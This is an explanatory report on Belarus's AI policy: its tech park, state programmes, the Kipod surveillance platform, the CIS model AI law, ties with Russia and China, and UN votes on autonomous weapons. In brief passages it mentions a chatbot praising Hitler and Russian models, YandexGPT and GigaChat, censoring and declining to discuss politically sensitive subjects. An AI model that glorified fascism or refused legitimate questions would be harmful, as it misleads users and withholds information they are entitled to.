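# Belarus: AI policy, alignment with Russia, votes on autonomous weapons and Western export controls

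## The High-Tech Park and who builds AI in Belarus

Belarus is a country of about nine million people between Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. Alexander Lukashenko has ruled it since 1994. In August 2020 the electoral commission credited him with about 80% of the vote in a presidential election that the opposition, the European Union and the United States rejected as neither free nor fair. Hundreds of thousands of people protested. Police detained tens of thousands over the following months, and most opposition leaders ended up in prison or abroad. Western governments imposed sanctions, and Lukashenko relied on Moscow for money and political backing. In February 2022 Russia used Belarusian territory to send troops towards Kyiv and fire missiles. Belarus kept its own army out of Ukraine, but its part in the invasion led to heavier sanctions.

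Belarus's closest formal tie to Russia is the Union State, an integration arrangement under a 1999 treaty in which the two countries have joint bodies and programmes but remain separate states. Belarus also belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), a customs and economic union with Russia, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) is a looser association of former Soviet states. Its Interparliamentary Assembly issues model laws, which have no legal force until a state enacts its own version.

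### The Park's rules

Companies registered with the High-Tech Park do much of Belarus's commercial software work. The Park, which Lukashenko created by decree in 2005, is a legal regime, though it also has a campus in Minsk. A company anywhere in Belarus can register and receive the Park's privileges without moving.

Registered companies, which Belarusian law calls residents, pay no profit tax or value-added tax on their core business and instead pay 1% of their revenue to the Park's administration. They owe social contributions only on the part of each salary up to the national average wage, a large saving when programmers earn several times that average. Staff originally paid income tax at a reduced rate of 9%. The state thus supports the industry mainly through tax breaks rather than funding or contracts.

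In December 2017, Lukashenko signed Decree No. 8, "On the Development of the Digital Economy", which extended the park's legal regime to 2049 and expanded the list of permitted activities, which includes AI. The decree legalised the issue and exchange of crypto tokens. It also let park residents use contract forms borrowed from English law, such as convertible loans and options, which foreign investors in start-ups expect.

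Mikalai Halka was sceptical of the decree in *IT In Country With Cryptophilous Economy*, a column that the opposition site Charter 97 ran before the signing. Halka noted that the Park's director was already calling it a revolution, but replied that Belarus had kilometres of good laws on paper and that the officials who apply them undo much of what they promise. The warning was fair in at least one respect, since the government raised the income tax on Park staff to the ordinary 13% from 2021.

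Belarusian companies, including foreign-owned ones, and individual entrepreneurs may apply to become residents of the Park. Applicants submit a business plan that fits the permitted activities, and the Park's supervisory board decides whether to admit them. Residents must keep to those activities and report to the administration, and the board can revoke their status. The Park can therefore influence companies through admission and tax relief, but these powers do not allow it to tell a company what to build.

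Lukashenko would like something closer to that. In his December 2025 address, he told the government and the Park to make sure that IT teams put Belarusian projects ahead of "supporting large companies in the United States or other countries", according to BelTA's *Lukashenko urges IT sector to drive national projects* (2025). BelTA is the state news agency, so this is presumably the wording he wanted on record. The instruction suggests that many residents still choose their own customers, and often choose foreign ones.

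### How big the Park is

By the Park's count, its exports peaked at about $3.2 billion in 2021, but companies had already begun to leave. In September 2020 police raided the Minsk office of PandaDoc, a maker of document software, and detained four managers, after its co-founder Mikita Mikado had offered financial help to police officers who resigned over the violence. PandaDoc moved its staff abroad. The invasion of Ukraine also gave companies a commercial reason to leave, because Western clients became wary of contractors in Belarus. In April 2022 Wargaming, maker of the game *World of Tanks* and one of the best-known companies from Minsk, announced it would leave both Belarus and Russia.

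Lukashenko gave the current official figures in a May 2026 speech, which his office summarised in *5th Eurasian Economic Forum in Astana*. He said the Park had over 1,000 companies and over 60,000 employees, and that in 2025 it produced 2.7% of GDP, earned $3 billion in total and exported nearly $2 billion of services, or 16.6% of the country's service exports. His communications minister, Kirill Zalessky, had given the same headcount and export figure in December 2025, in remarks published by the Brest Regional Executive Committee.

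These figures measure different things, and none isolates AI. The $3 billion is residents' total sales and the $2 billion is their sales abroad, so roughly $1 billion came from customers in Belarus. The 60,000 includes all employees of resident companies, whatever their work. The GDP share is narrower than the 4.7% that the Eurasian Development Bank (ЕАБР, 2026) gives for the whole "information and communication" sector, which includes telephone and internet operators unconnected to the Park.

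ЕАБР also reports that Park exports grew by 12% in 2025. This is consistent with a slump, because it implies exports of about $1.8 billion in 2024 and leaves the 2025 total more than a third below the peak. The bank is not much of an independent check, since Belarus is one of the states that own it and the data presumably come from the Park itself.

Independent reporting gives a different picture, though mostly without numbers. *Belarus and digital future* (2026), published by the independent Belarusian news outlet Pozirk, describes three phases in the government's approach. In the late 2010s the government left the industry alone, without quite understanding it. After 2020 it cracked down on IT businesses because part of the IT community had backed the protests, and sanctions and the departure of engineers damaged the industry further. Now officials accept AI as inevitable and try to present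 it as something they can control. Pozirk concludes that tax breaks were never enough, and that the industry also needed predictable rules, mobility and trust.

The official figures are consistent with this, because a sector can lose a large part of its business, stabilise at a lower level and then have a good year. The official headcount does not show who left. The 60,000 employees in 2026 may include many juniors in place of senior engineers, and neither Lukashenko nor Zalessky gave a breakdown.

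The remaining AI companies do varied work. Funding figures are available for two of the Belarusian start-ups that ЕАБР highlights. Yope, an app for sharing photos in private groups, has raised $4.65 million and has about 2.2 million monthly users. Sleepagotchi, a blockchain game that rewards people for going to bed on time, has raised $3.5 million. Three others, Xenia AI, ViSaver and Tomoru, work on computer vision, language processing and the automation of business tasks. None of these companies appears to be training large models of its own.

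### State institutes and factories

The main public-sector developer of AI is the United Institute of Informatics Problems, part of the National Academy of Sciences. It descends from the Institute of Technical Cybernetics of the 1960s, which Lukashenko likes to cite as proof that Belarus came to AI early. The Eurasian Development Bank (ЕАБР) reports that in 2023 the institute launched BELAI.BY, a platform to bring together AI developers from Belarus and other CIS countries so that ministries and firms would stop buying separate one-off systems. The same year, it released a web service that analyses chest X-rays and CT scans, marks areas of the lung that may show tuberculosis, pneumonia, bronchitis or a tumour, and sorts them by type.

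The institute was still exhibiting its lung software, LungExpert, in October 2026. SB News' *Belarus' scientists presented AI-based innovations at exhibition during forum in Minsk*, from the state newspaper's English service, lists it alongside tools for early drug development, a digital twin of a humanoid robot and neural networks that detect and track objects from drones. An exhibition is weak evidence of use, and the article gives no accuracy rates or number of hospitals using the system. In 2025 the institute also set up a scientific AI centre with a company registered in Great Stone, the Chinese-Belarusian industrial park.

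The National Academy of Sciences, which runs the institute, has less autonomy than it did. BelTA's *Lukashenko okays large-scale changes in National Academy of Sciences* (2026) describes a decree of 19 October 2026 that closes or reorganises some of the academy's research bodies, makes its top officers civil servants, and lets its chairman hire and fire the heads of subordinate institutes.

State manufacturers also build AI into machines. Lukashenko claimed in Astana that smart systems raise productivity in quarries by more than 20%, giving the truck maker BelAZ as an example, and that similar technology on farm machinery cuts crop losses by a quarter. Pozirk dismissed the speech as lacking substance. That is slightly harsh, since Lukashenko did give figures, but he gave no baseline or source for them.

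The government is counting on a new university, the Academy of Intellectual Technologies (some official translations have "Intelligent"), to supply future staff. *Should We Spend Money on This Today?*, from the independent outlet Reform.news, reported that Lukashenko questioned at a planning meeting whether the institution should exist at all. He nevertheless signed the founding decree on 10 September 2026, and teaching starts on 1 September 2027, according to BelTA's *Belarus' Academy of Intellectual Technologies to open in September 2027* (2026). School-leavers, students, working specialists and scientists may apply, but they must bring an idea, an invention or a project. The education minister heads the supervisory board, which will include executives of the Park.

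The academy will admit at most 150 students a year across three schools, only one of which teaches AI, together with digital finance, according to Reform.news' *Academy of Intellectual Technologies to Admit Up to 150 Students Annually*. It will assign students to particular companies from the start of the course. They will work on real production tasks and defend a start-up project instead of a thesis, according to BelTA's *Academy of Intellectual Technologies* (2026). Even if every graduate stays in Belarus, 150 people a year is a small addition to a Park with over 60,000 employees.

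### The "Digital Belarus" programme

Public money for AI comes largely through "Digital Belarus", the state programme for 2026–2030. The Council of Ministers approved it on 30 December 2025 as resolution No. 793. The communications ministry, which runs it, describes its contents in *Дзяржаўная праграма «Лічбавая Беларусь» на 2026-2030 гады*. There are 21 measures and a budget of about 1.08 billion Belarusian roubles, in three subprogrammes:

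- "Data Economy" covers communications services, the quality of government data and applied digital tools, including AI.
- "Digital State" is about moving dealings between citizens and officials online, under the slogan "the state in your pocket".
- "Digital Sovereignty" aims at a software ecosystem that does not depend on imports.

ЕАБР identifies three AI projects in the programme. The first, due by 2028, adds AI to the national system that handles petitions and complaints from citizens and companies. The second, also due by 2028, is a national computing base for AI, which is the most exposed of the three to Western chip restrictions. The third, due by 2030, is a system for forecasting the supply of resources. The programme also aims for 15% of organisations to be using big data and AI by 2030. This target measures adoption, so an organisation that licensed a foreign product would seem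 to help meet it as much as one that bought from a Park resident.

It is unclear how much of the programme's budget is for AI. ЕАБР gives a figure of 317,133,791.2 roubles (about $112.6 million) for 2026–2030, which is about 29% of the whole budget. It says this sum is for "these tasks" directly after describing the programme's digital projects and the 15% target, which covers big data as well as AI. The figure is therefore safer to read as an upper bound on the programme's planned AI spending than as an AI budget. Even if all of it went to AI, it would come to about $22.5 million a year. In Armenia, a much smaller country, the first phase of a single private data centre is costing $500 million, according to ЕАБР.

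The programme is at an early stage. On 29 September 2026, nine months into it, Prime Minister Aleksandr Turchin met ministers about a state digital platform named "Artificial Intelligence". SB News' *Belarus' PM held meeting on use of AI technologies* reported that Turchin told them the aim was "to take an initial look at the practical benefits".

In December 2025 the government approved ten pilot projects, eight of them proposed by Park residents. ЕАБР describes all ten as AI projects, but the communications ministry's announcement, *Расширяем горизонты* (2025), mentions AI in only four. Three of those analyse medical images, partly to make up for a shortage of radiologists, and the fourth is a chatbot that helps users find statistics and the right code for a type of business. The other six are a timetabling system to replace Excel in schools and universities, controls for sewage treatment,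 planning software for clothing factories, a tool for managing consent to the use of personal data, and two health projects on diagnostics and patient privacy. Some of these six may well use machine learning.

In the pilots, the state picks the problem and supplies the hospital or sewage plant, and a private company with tax privileges writes the software. This arrangement is not worrying when the product is a timetable.

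### Synesis and Kipod

Synesis, a Minsk software company that was a Park resident, supplied software to the police. Its main product, Kipod, is a video-recognition platform that collects footage from many cameras and lets an operator search it for a face or a number plate instead of watching hours of recordings. In 2017 Lukashenko ordered a national public-safety monitoring system that would connect cameras across the country, and Kipod became its software.

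On 17 December 2020, four months after the election, the Council of the European Union put Synesis on its Belarus sanctions list. The listing freezes any assets the company has in the EU and bars Europeans from giving it funds. The Council said Synesis was responsible for the repression of civil society and the democratic opposition because it gave the authorities a surveillance platform that can search video and recognise faces. The Council named the Interior Ministry and the KGB, Belarus's security service, as users of the platform.

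Synesis denied that its technology had served to hunt down protesters, and took the listing to the EU's General Court.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. There was never much doubt that Kipod can recognise faces, since the company sold that capability. The purpose of the national system implies that the security agencies had access to it. There is much less public evidence that officers used it to identify particular people who marched in 2020. Police had other ways to find protesters, including informers, seized phones and photographs on social media, and an arrest rarely reveals which method led to it.

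Under EU law, the Council must show a solid factual basis for at least one sufficient reason to list a company, but it does not have to trace individual arrests. Supplying the tool to the agencies that carried out the repression can be a sufficient reason. A listing can therefore be justified even if the company is telling the truth about what it knows of its customers' searches.

Synesis had the same kind of tax relief as a company developing games for American customers, but its most important client at home was the government. It therefore doesn't fit the usual picture of the Park as an export zone that the state leaves alone. Demand for such products continues. The first "Digital Belarus" measure on the communications ministry's list is to install video surveillance, including AI-based video analytics, in apartment blocks and company premises.

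## Digital sovereignty, the planned AI law and cooperation with Russia

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to run and regulate its own data, software and computing without depending on foreign suppliers or rules. Belarusian officials use the phrase, and similar terms such as "technological sovereignty", for at least three goals: domestically produced software, control of information, and independence from foreign powers. These goals can conflict. For example, a Russian-built filter for online content would tighten the government's control of information but make it more dependent on Moscow.

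The Information Security Concept, which the Security Council of Belarus adopted in March 2019, contains the nearest thing to an official definition of digital sovereignty. It defines "information sovereignty" as the state's exclusive right to set the rules for national information resources, run an independent information policy at home and abroad, and build its own information infrastructure. The definition makes no exception for Russia. The parliamentary assembly of the CSTO, a Russian-led military alliance, lists the concept among the Belarusian strategy documents that touch on AI.

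### Whether sovereignty includes independence from Russia

In the "Digital Belarus" programme, sovereignty mainly means domestically made software. In July 2026, Roman Golovchenko, chairman of the National Bank, similarly praised Belarusian banks for building their own AI models instead of buying "external boxed solutions", according to BelTA's *Golovchenko* (2026). He was speaking at the head office of Sber Bank, the Belarusian subsidiary of Russia's Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat language models. It is unclear whether he would count a model as Belarusian if the subsidiary had adapted it from one of Sberbank's.

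Gennady Lepeshko, who chairs the Belarusian parliament's committee on national security, said that Belarus and Russia are working together to replace imported software, according to *Belarus and Russia to Join Forces in Data Protection* on the Russian technology news site www1.ru. He evidently does not want to replace Russian software.

Russia defines sovereign AI more narrowly. Its government's draft AI law of March 2026 reserved the label "sovereign" for models that Russian legal entities create in Russia on Russian data (www1.ru, 2026). *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (www1.ru, 2026) reported that by June the bill had lost many of its other provisions but still required models in the top category to be developed entirely by a Russian legal entity and run on infrastructure in Russia. A second category allowed open-source components as long as the key development was Russian. Only models in these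 two categories could receive state support or run on critical infrastructure. Under these rules, a model built by a Belarusian company would count as foreign in Russia, regardless of the commitments in the Union State treaty.

Officials are less consistent about control of information. Pozirk's *Belarusian officials set to keep AI under strict control* (2025) quotes the communications minister, Kirill Zalessky, as wanting AI to process data "without the risk of losing or transferring this data abroad". Taken literally, "abroad" includes Russia. Yet in Astana in May 2026, according to his presidential website, Lukashenko called for a common EAEU space of industrial and consumer data for training AI. His only conditions were that sharing be safe and take account of each member's peculiarities. Lepeshko also cites the Union State's Security Concept of December 2024, which makes a "unified information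 space" with Russia a strategic interest. That is hard to reconcile with the exclusive right in the 2019 definition.

The trade ministry is drafting a bill on online marketplaces, aggregators and delivery services that would require major foreign platforms to open a legal entity or branch in Belarus, according to BelTA's *Belarus drafts law on digital intermediary platforms* (2026). The requirement would bind Russian companies, because the big foreign marketplaces in Belarus, Wildberries and Ozon, are Russian. But the ministry presents it as consumer protection, and the bill is not about AI.

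When Belarusian officials speak of independence from foreign powers, they usually mean Western ones. Lukashenko said in Astana that Belarus refuses to "blindly copy foreign technologies" and should not depend on the "good will" of the centres of power. He called for closer cooperation within the EAEU, whose largest member by far is Russia. In February 2026 he proposed making the "technological sovereignty" of the Union State, which Belarus forms with Russia, the central priority of its plan for 2027–29. OSW, a Polish state research centre on Eastern Europe, interprets this in *No breakthrough as planned* as a way to soften Western sanctions.

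So the 2019 definition covers independence from Russia, but officials do not present that independence as an aim. Even if they wanted it, they would have good reason not to say so, because Belarus's trade with Russia came to nearly $55 billion in 2025, by Lukashenko's figure, and his government has relied on Moscow since 2020.

### The CIS model law

Belarus's main contribution to AI law so far is a non-binding model law. The CIS Interparliamentary Assembly opened a competition to draft it in May 2023, and the United Institute of Informatics Problems in Minsk won. BelTA reported that same month that Belarus "has developed" the law, but the drafting took nearly two more years.

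In BelTA's *Scientist comments on CIS model AI law* (2025), Sergei Kruglikov, the institute's director general, said his team of lawmakers, legal experts and engineers soon found "artificial intelligence" too vague a subject. They focused instead on the technologies that implement it, so the final title became "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies". He said the draft went through five rounds of review, each of which brought 40 to 45 pages of comments from member states. The Assembly's science and education commission approved the draft on 6 March 2025. Parliamentarians from eight countries took part, and the Russian senator Liliya Gumerova chaired the meeting, according to IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025). The full Assembly adopted the law on 18 April.

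According to ЕАБР's summary, the CIS text covers the whole life cycle of AI technologies, from research and design through testing, operation and monitoring to disposal. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. A state that adopted the CIS text in full would regulate its laboratories as well as its software vendors.

BelTA's *Belarus plans to start drawing up AI bill in 2026* (2025) gives the law's definition of AI as a system of technological solutions made up of computing infrastructure, software that uses machine learning "and/or other computational methods", and services for processing data and making decisions. The system must imitate human cognitive functions, including solving problems without a set algorithm, and produce results at least comparable to a person's on specific tasks.

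That definition depends partly on performance. It covers a face-recognition system that matches people as well as a police officer does, but arguably not a much less accurate one, even though the less accurate system is more likely to get the wrong person arrested.

The best-known product of Belarus's "own path" in AI regulation also takes its definition of AI largely from Russia. The wording follows, almost clause by clause, the definition in the national AI strategy that Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019. Russia put that definition into a federal law the next year. The similarity does not show that Moscow dictated the text, because the drafters needed wording that all the member states could accept and Russia already had a definition in force.

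While the drafting was still under way, two Russian legal scholars, Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025), reviewed the CIS states' rules in *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*. They found that every state thought regulation important but none clearly understood several basic issues, including what the rules should cover and whom they should bind. The MGIMO AI Centre (2025), at Moscow's diplomatic university, reported that on 20 March 2025, four weeks before the vote, an expert council of the Assembly and the regional communications body was still stressing the need for clear concepts.

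Pozirk notes that the model law uses the categories "high-risk systems" and "prohibited systems". The EU's act has similar categories. A state that enacts its own version can decide which systems belong in each category, and this matters more than the labels. It could use the "prohibited" category to ban systems that manipulate voters, or to ban systems that "undermine public morality".

According to Kruglikov, the model law covers the aims of state regulation, the powers of regulators, the rights of developers and researchers, international cooperation, and the collection, storage and protection of data. He does not mention liability, though it came up during the drafting. *State Regulation of Relations in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper with proposals for the model law, raised the problem of AI systems that harm human life and health. In any case, an injured patient could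 not sue under a model law. Each state would have to decide whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor pays when software misses a tumour, and what duties each of them has beforehand.

### The Belarusian bill

Belarus has been slow to turn the model law into national law. In August 2025 Kruglikov told BelTA that two presidential advisory councils had recommended AI legislation, and that the institute had submitted the paperwork to put a bill on the 2026 legislative agenda. A working group of 42 specialists from different ministries would draft it, starting with a glossary taken from the model law. The country would also have a concept and a strategy for AI development.

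Kruglikov also said that his side had consulted nearly all the relevant ministries and agencies, and that they had endorsed the National Academy of Sciences as the AI regulator. The choice is awkward because the academy would regulate a field in which its own institute builds products. The institute also wrote the model law and hopes to host the national committee on AI standards.

Kruglikov spoke only of starting work on the AI law in 2026, and BelTA's *Belarus to draft AI development concept* (2025) quotes his warning that passing a law "can take several years". ЕАБР overstated this timetable in June 2026 when it wrote that Belarus planned to create the law that year. The concept was to be a short-term document because the technology changes so quickly. ЕАБР reports that Zalessky has since told an advisory council of the upper chamber that the concept is being prepared, and that Belarus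 still has no dedicated AI law, only scattered mentions of AI in other laws.

As of December 2026, Belarus still seems to have no AI bill before parliament. In July the state newspaper *SB. Belarus Segodnya* quoted a deputy director general at the academy saying that AI needs a clear legislative basis. The newspaper raised the need for legislation again in October, covered a conference on legal regulation at the academy in November, and featured experts discussing "special legislation" for AI on 4 December. The state's main newspaper would be unlikely to keep making the case for a law if a bill were already before parliament. Kazakhstan adopted the first dedicated AI law in the EAEU on 17 November 2025, according to *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026).

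A narrower rule may come sooner. In June 2026 the state television channel ONT reported a planned amendment to the law on personal data. Companies that use AI would have to warn people of this and provide a human specialist when a decision has legal consequences.

### The argument over control

Officials want to regulate AI partly for reasons that few European regulators would object to. Kruglikov asks who can confirm that what happens inside the "black box" is correct, and wants proof that a system will do no harm before anyone relies on it. Sergei Sivets, chairman of the Constitutional Court, wants legal safeguards against discrimination and arbitrary decisions, and does not want AI to replace officials' responsibility, according to BelTA's *Belarus' Constitutional Court chief* (2026). Sivets also wants a balance between innovation and "traditional values", which is much harder to turn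 into a legal test.

At a meeting in October 2025, Natalla Kachanava, speaker of the upper chamber, warned that AI without oversight could bring an "avalanche-like surge in challenges for society and the state". Officials at the meeting recommended learning from Russian and Chinese regulation.

Pozirk regards such warnings as a pretext. It says the category of "prohibited systems" would let the authorities ban whatever they dislike in the name of security or morality, and that the law will bring filters, licences and mandatory approvals to keep foreign algorithms out. It also argues that Belarus cannot afford the technology behind Chinese-style control and would end up with inconsistent, partial controls, and that a "patriotic AI" trained on official reports and Lukashenko's speeches would produce output of the same quality as those texts.

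The practical objection is strong, given the size of the "Digital Belarus" budget. The prediction about licences and filters is a guess, because there is no public draft to check. The one concrete AI rule planned, the right to a human specialist, would protect citizens, but ONT describes it as a duty on companies. Belarusians have more to fear from the police, who can use Kipod to search video for faces, than from companies.

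How well the AI law protects citizens will depend largely on whether it binds the security services. Russia's March 2026 draft excluded defence, state security and emergencies. If Belarus copies that exclusion, Sivets's safeguards could apply to a bank that refuses a loan but not to the KGB. Even without an exclusion, a citizen would need a court willing to rule against the security services, and Belarusian courts have shown little willingness to do so since 2020.

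### What exists with Russia

The most ambitious joint project has only been announced. In July 2025 Sergei Glazyev, a Russian economist who is state secretary of the Union State, said that Russia and Belarus would develop a "sovereign AI system that can be trusted" based on traditional values, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'*. Glazyev argued that American and Chinese models leave young people open to manipulation, and cited a prominent chatbot that had glorified fascism. He did not name it but presumably meant Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which had praised Hitler that month.

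Glazyev did not define traditional values. He promised objective information, but the existing Russian models are a poor starting point for that. The Moscow Times cites a Ghent University study in which YandexGPT and GigaChat showed the most political censorship of 14 leading models, ahead of the Chinese ones. The two Russian models often declined to discuss sensitive subjects or sent users to other sources.

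Nearly a year and a half later, there is no sign of a product, a budget or a named developer. Glazyev returned to the theme on 3 November 2026, saying that "technofascism" had emerged in the largest Western IT companies, as reported in ПРАЙМ's *Глазьев заявил о "технофашизме" в западных IT-компаниях* (2026).

Lepeshko says that, besides the Security Concept, the two presidents have signed several documents on protecting information, and that the countries are aligning their AI rules. Neither country's AI law was final when he spoke, so they can only have been aligning drafts and intentions. The shared definition of AI is the clearest example of this alignment so far.

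Technical standards are further along. In May 2026 Aleksandr Burak, first deputy head of the state standards committee, said that Belarus would draw on Russian expertise to adopt 20 to 25 AI standards by the end of the year (Radio Belarus, *Belarus to introduce 20-25 new AI standards in 2026*, 2026). Belarus also sits on interstate technical committee 566, where CIS countries jointly write AI standards. The committee has standardised terms and definitions and is working on how to assess the quality of AI systems and describe their life cycle.

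Some of the content behind this apparent dependence on Russia comes from international standards, which two countries can adopt without either copying the other. The life-cycle standard follows an international document, and Burak's specialists are guided by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has 42 AI standards ready and 49 in development. Belarus follows that work only as an observer, through the company Giprosvyaz.

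There is little evidence of working joint systems. Lepeshko mentions joint tools against malicious software but names none. He also says that troops at the Zapad-2025 military exercise in September 2025 practised protecting forces from cyberattacks with robotic systems and AI. This shows that the two armies train together, which they did long before AI. Lukashenko said in Astana that Belarusian mining and farm machines with smart systems have worked in Russia for years, but these are Belarusian exports.

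The Union State's general record is a reason for caution about the rest. OSW reports that when the Supreme State Council met on 26 February 2026, the two countries had completed 125 of the 310 measures in their 2024–26 plan, or 40%, with more than 70% of the time gone. They have never fully carried out a three-year plan, according to OSW. The count is crude because it treats a minor regulation and a major programme alike, and some measures may be nearly finished. Still, those measures were in an agreed plan, while Glazyev announced the AI system halfway through the plan's term. Its prospects therefore look worse than theirs unless the next plan funds it.

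### The EAEU statement and the ties with China

Belarus also pursues AI cooperation through the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), whose leaders signed a joint statement on the responsible development of AI on 29 May 2026 (TV BRICS, *EAEU countries adopt joint statement on responsible development of AI*, 2026). Lukashenko compared AI to the atom and said the task was to keep it "peaceful" and prevent it from becoming a weapon of mass destruction. Belarus had, however, voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

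The leaders wanted different things from cooperation. Lukashenko argued that no country can create, train and deploy modern AI models alone, and asked for shared industry platforms and common certification. Sadyr Japarov of Kyrgyzstan called for joint models and data centres so that members would be "equal architects" of the digital agenda. Putin welcomed working with partners but said that Russia was one of perhaps only a few countries already building sovereign AI platforms. Belarus and Kyrgyzstan need to pool resources more than Russia does, which gives Moscow more influence over the terms. The statement shows that the five governments agree on principles for "responsible" AI, which does not mean they will build anything together.

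China is a partner for Belarus outside the Russian-led groups. In 2026 Belarus became a founding state of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated. In September the National Academy of Sciences and Jilin University signed an agreement to set up a joint laboratory for AI and new materials. Vladimir Pertsov, first deputy head of Lukashenko's administration, reported both developments in a speech to the World Internet Conference, according to BelTA's *Pertsov* (2026). He hoped that WAICO's members would exchange technology and legal practice, and that Belarus could train staff and develop standards through the AI application centres Xi Jinping has proposed.

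Belarus has joined WAICO, and the agreement on the laboratory has been signed, though Pertsov still described the laboratory in terms of hopes. Neither step puts Belarus at odds with Moscow, which has its own close ties with Beijing. But they do show that Minsk doesn't take its AI policy from Glazyev, the Union State's secretary. He had named Chinese models as a danger to the young, and Belarus still signed up with a Chinese university and a Chinese-led organisation.

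## Votes against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons

Belarus and Russia are the only states that voted against all three UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, though states still dispute the exact definition.

A General Assembly resolution is a non-binding recommendation, so a state that votes yes can go on building autonomous weapons. But the Assembly can order reports, hold meetings and, by majority vote, open treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. These powers, and the lack of a veto, help explain why governments fight over resolutions with very mild wording.

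Members vote on each resolution twice. The First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, usually votes on the draft in early November. The full Assembly, or plenary, normally votes in December, and only it can adopt the resolution. All 193 member states sit in both, so the totals differ mainly because some delegations miss one of the votes or change position between them.

### The resolutions and the results

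Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against General Assembly resolution 78/241 of 22 December 2023, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons and report on them. The resulting UN report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), summarises what governments wrote about definitions, risks, possible benefits and next steps.

A year later, in resolution 79/62, the Assembly arranged informal consultations in New York. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). India switched to abstaining and Mali to voting in favour.

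The 2025 resolution, 80/57, was more modest. It ordered no new consultations and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges". Its main request was to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework in Geneva where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked them to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots was disappointed by how limited the resolution was. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States still voted against it in the plenary. The United States had voted in favour in both previous years.

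In 2026 the First Committee approved a fourth resolution with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total does not show how Belarus voted. After three votes against, it probably voted against again, but this is unconfirmed. The plenary vote is expected in early December, as in 2024 (2 December) and 2025 (1 December), but there is no confirmed result as of 5 December 2026.

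The table gives the plenary results for autonomous weapons, along with two related votes from December 2025.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining | Belarus | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Abstained | Against |
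| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Not against | Against |

### What Belarus has said

Belarus's reasons for voting against these resolutions are unclear. Delegations can explain their votes in the First Committee, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Belarus among the states that did so on autonomous weapons. The states listed include Russia, the United States, China, India, Iran and Israel.

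According to the same list, the Belarusian delegation that year explained its position on military AI, regional disarmament and information security, and made general statements on weapons in space. It may have mentioned autonomous weapons in one of those speeches, but it apparently did not think its vote on them needed a separate explanation.

If anything, Belarusian leaders' general statements about dangerous technology suggest support for the UN resolutions. On 28 November 2024, at a summit of the CSTO military alliance, Lukashenko called for a common legal mechanism to control new deadly weapons, according to BelTA's *Lukashenko suggests creating mechanism of control over deadly weapons* (2024). He mentioned laser, hypersonic, quantum and electromagnetic arms. Four days later, Belarus voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons.

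In September 2025 Foreign Minister Maxim Ryzhenkov told the UN Security Council that AI poses serious risks if it gets out of human control, according to the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Minister of Foreign Affairs of Belarus M.Ryzhenkov takes part* (2025). He also objected to excluding countries from the technology.

These positions are compatible with the votes if Belarus wants rules but dislikes the forum or the resolutions' sponsors. Lukashenko wanted the CSTO to lead the work on his mechanism, which would give Moscow a large say in it. But neither man gave this as a reason for voting no.

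### Russia's argument

Russia has explained itself at length. Its delegate, Belousov, set out the case in November 2023, as recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023), and Russia repeated most of it a year later in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). These are Russia's reasons, and Belarus may or may not share them. The core of the case runs as follows:

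1. The CCW's group of governmental experts is the right forum for autonomous weapons.
2. A separate discussion in the General Assembly undermines that group.
3. States should therefore vote against the Assembly's resolutions.

Russia argues that the CCW expert group is the right forum because all the key states developing such weapons take part in it, and because it balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The point about participation is reasonable, since a treaty will not bind the main military powers if they refuse to join it. The United States made a similar argument in 2023, when it called the CCW "uniquely appropriate" for the subject.

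Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that the consensus rule lets a single state block an agreement that the majority wants. Creutz, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, makes the same criticism of the great powers in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026).

States have bypassed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) before, when they negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside it. Russia never joined that treaty, but Belarus did, and it finished destroying its stockpile of anti-personnel mines in 2017, according to The Monitor's *cluster munition ban policy*. So Belarus has accepted at least one weapons treaty from outside the forum that Russia prefers.

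The claim that the Assembly undermines the CCW is weaker. Russia said in 2023 that the sponsors meant to move the subject to the UN, and in 2024 that the New York consultations could hinder the search for consensus in Geneva. It added that the consultations would contribute nothing new because the expert group is already open to states outside the convention.

The New York consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended, do not appear to have damaged the expert group's work in Geneva, which continued afterwards. In September 2025, 42 states told the group that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This does not prove that the New York meetings helped, and Russia would presumably not count growing pressure for a treaty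 as progress.

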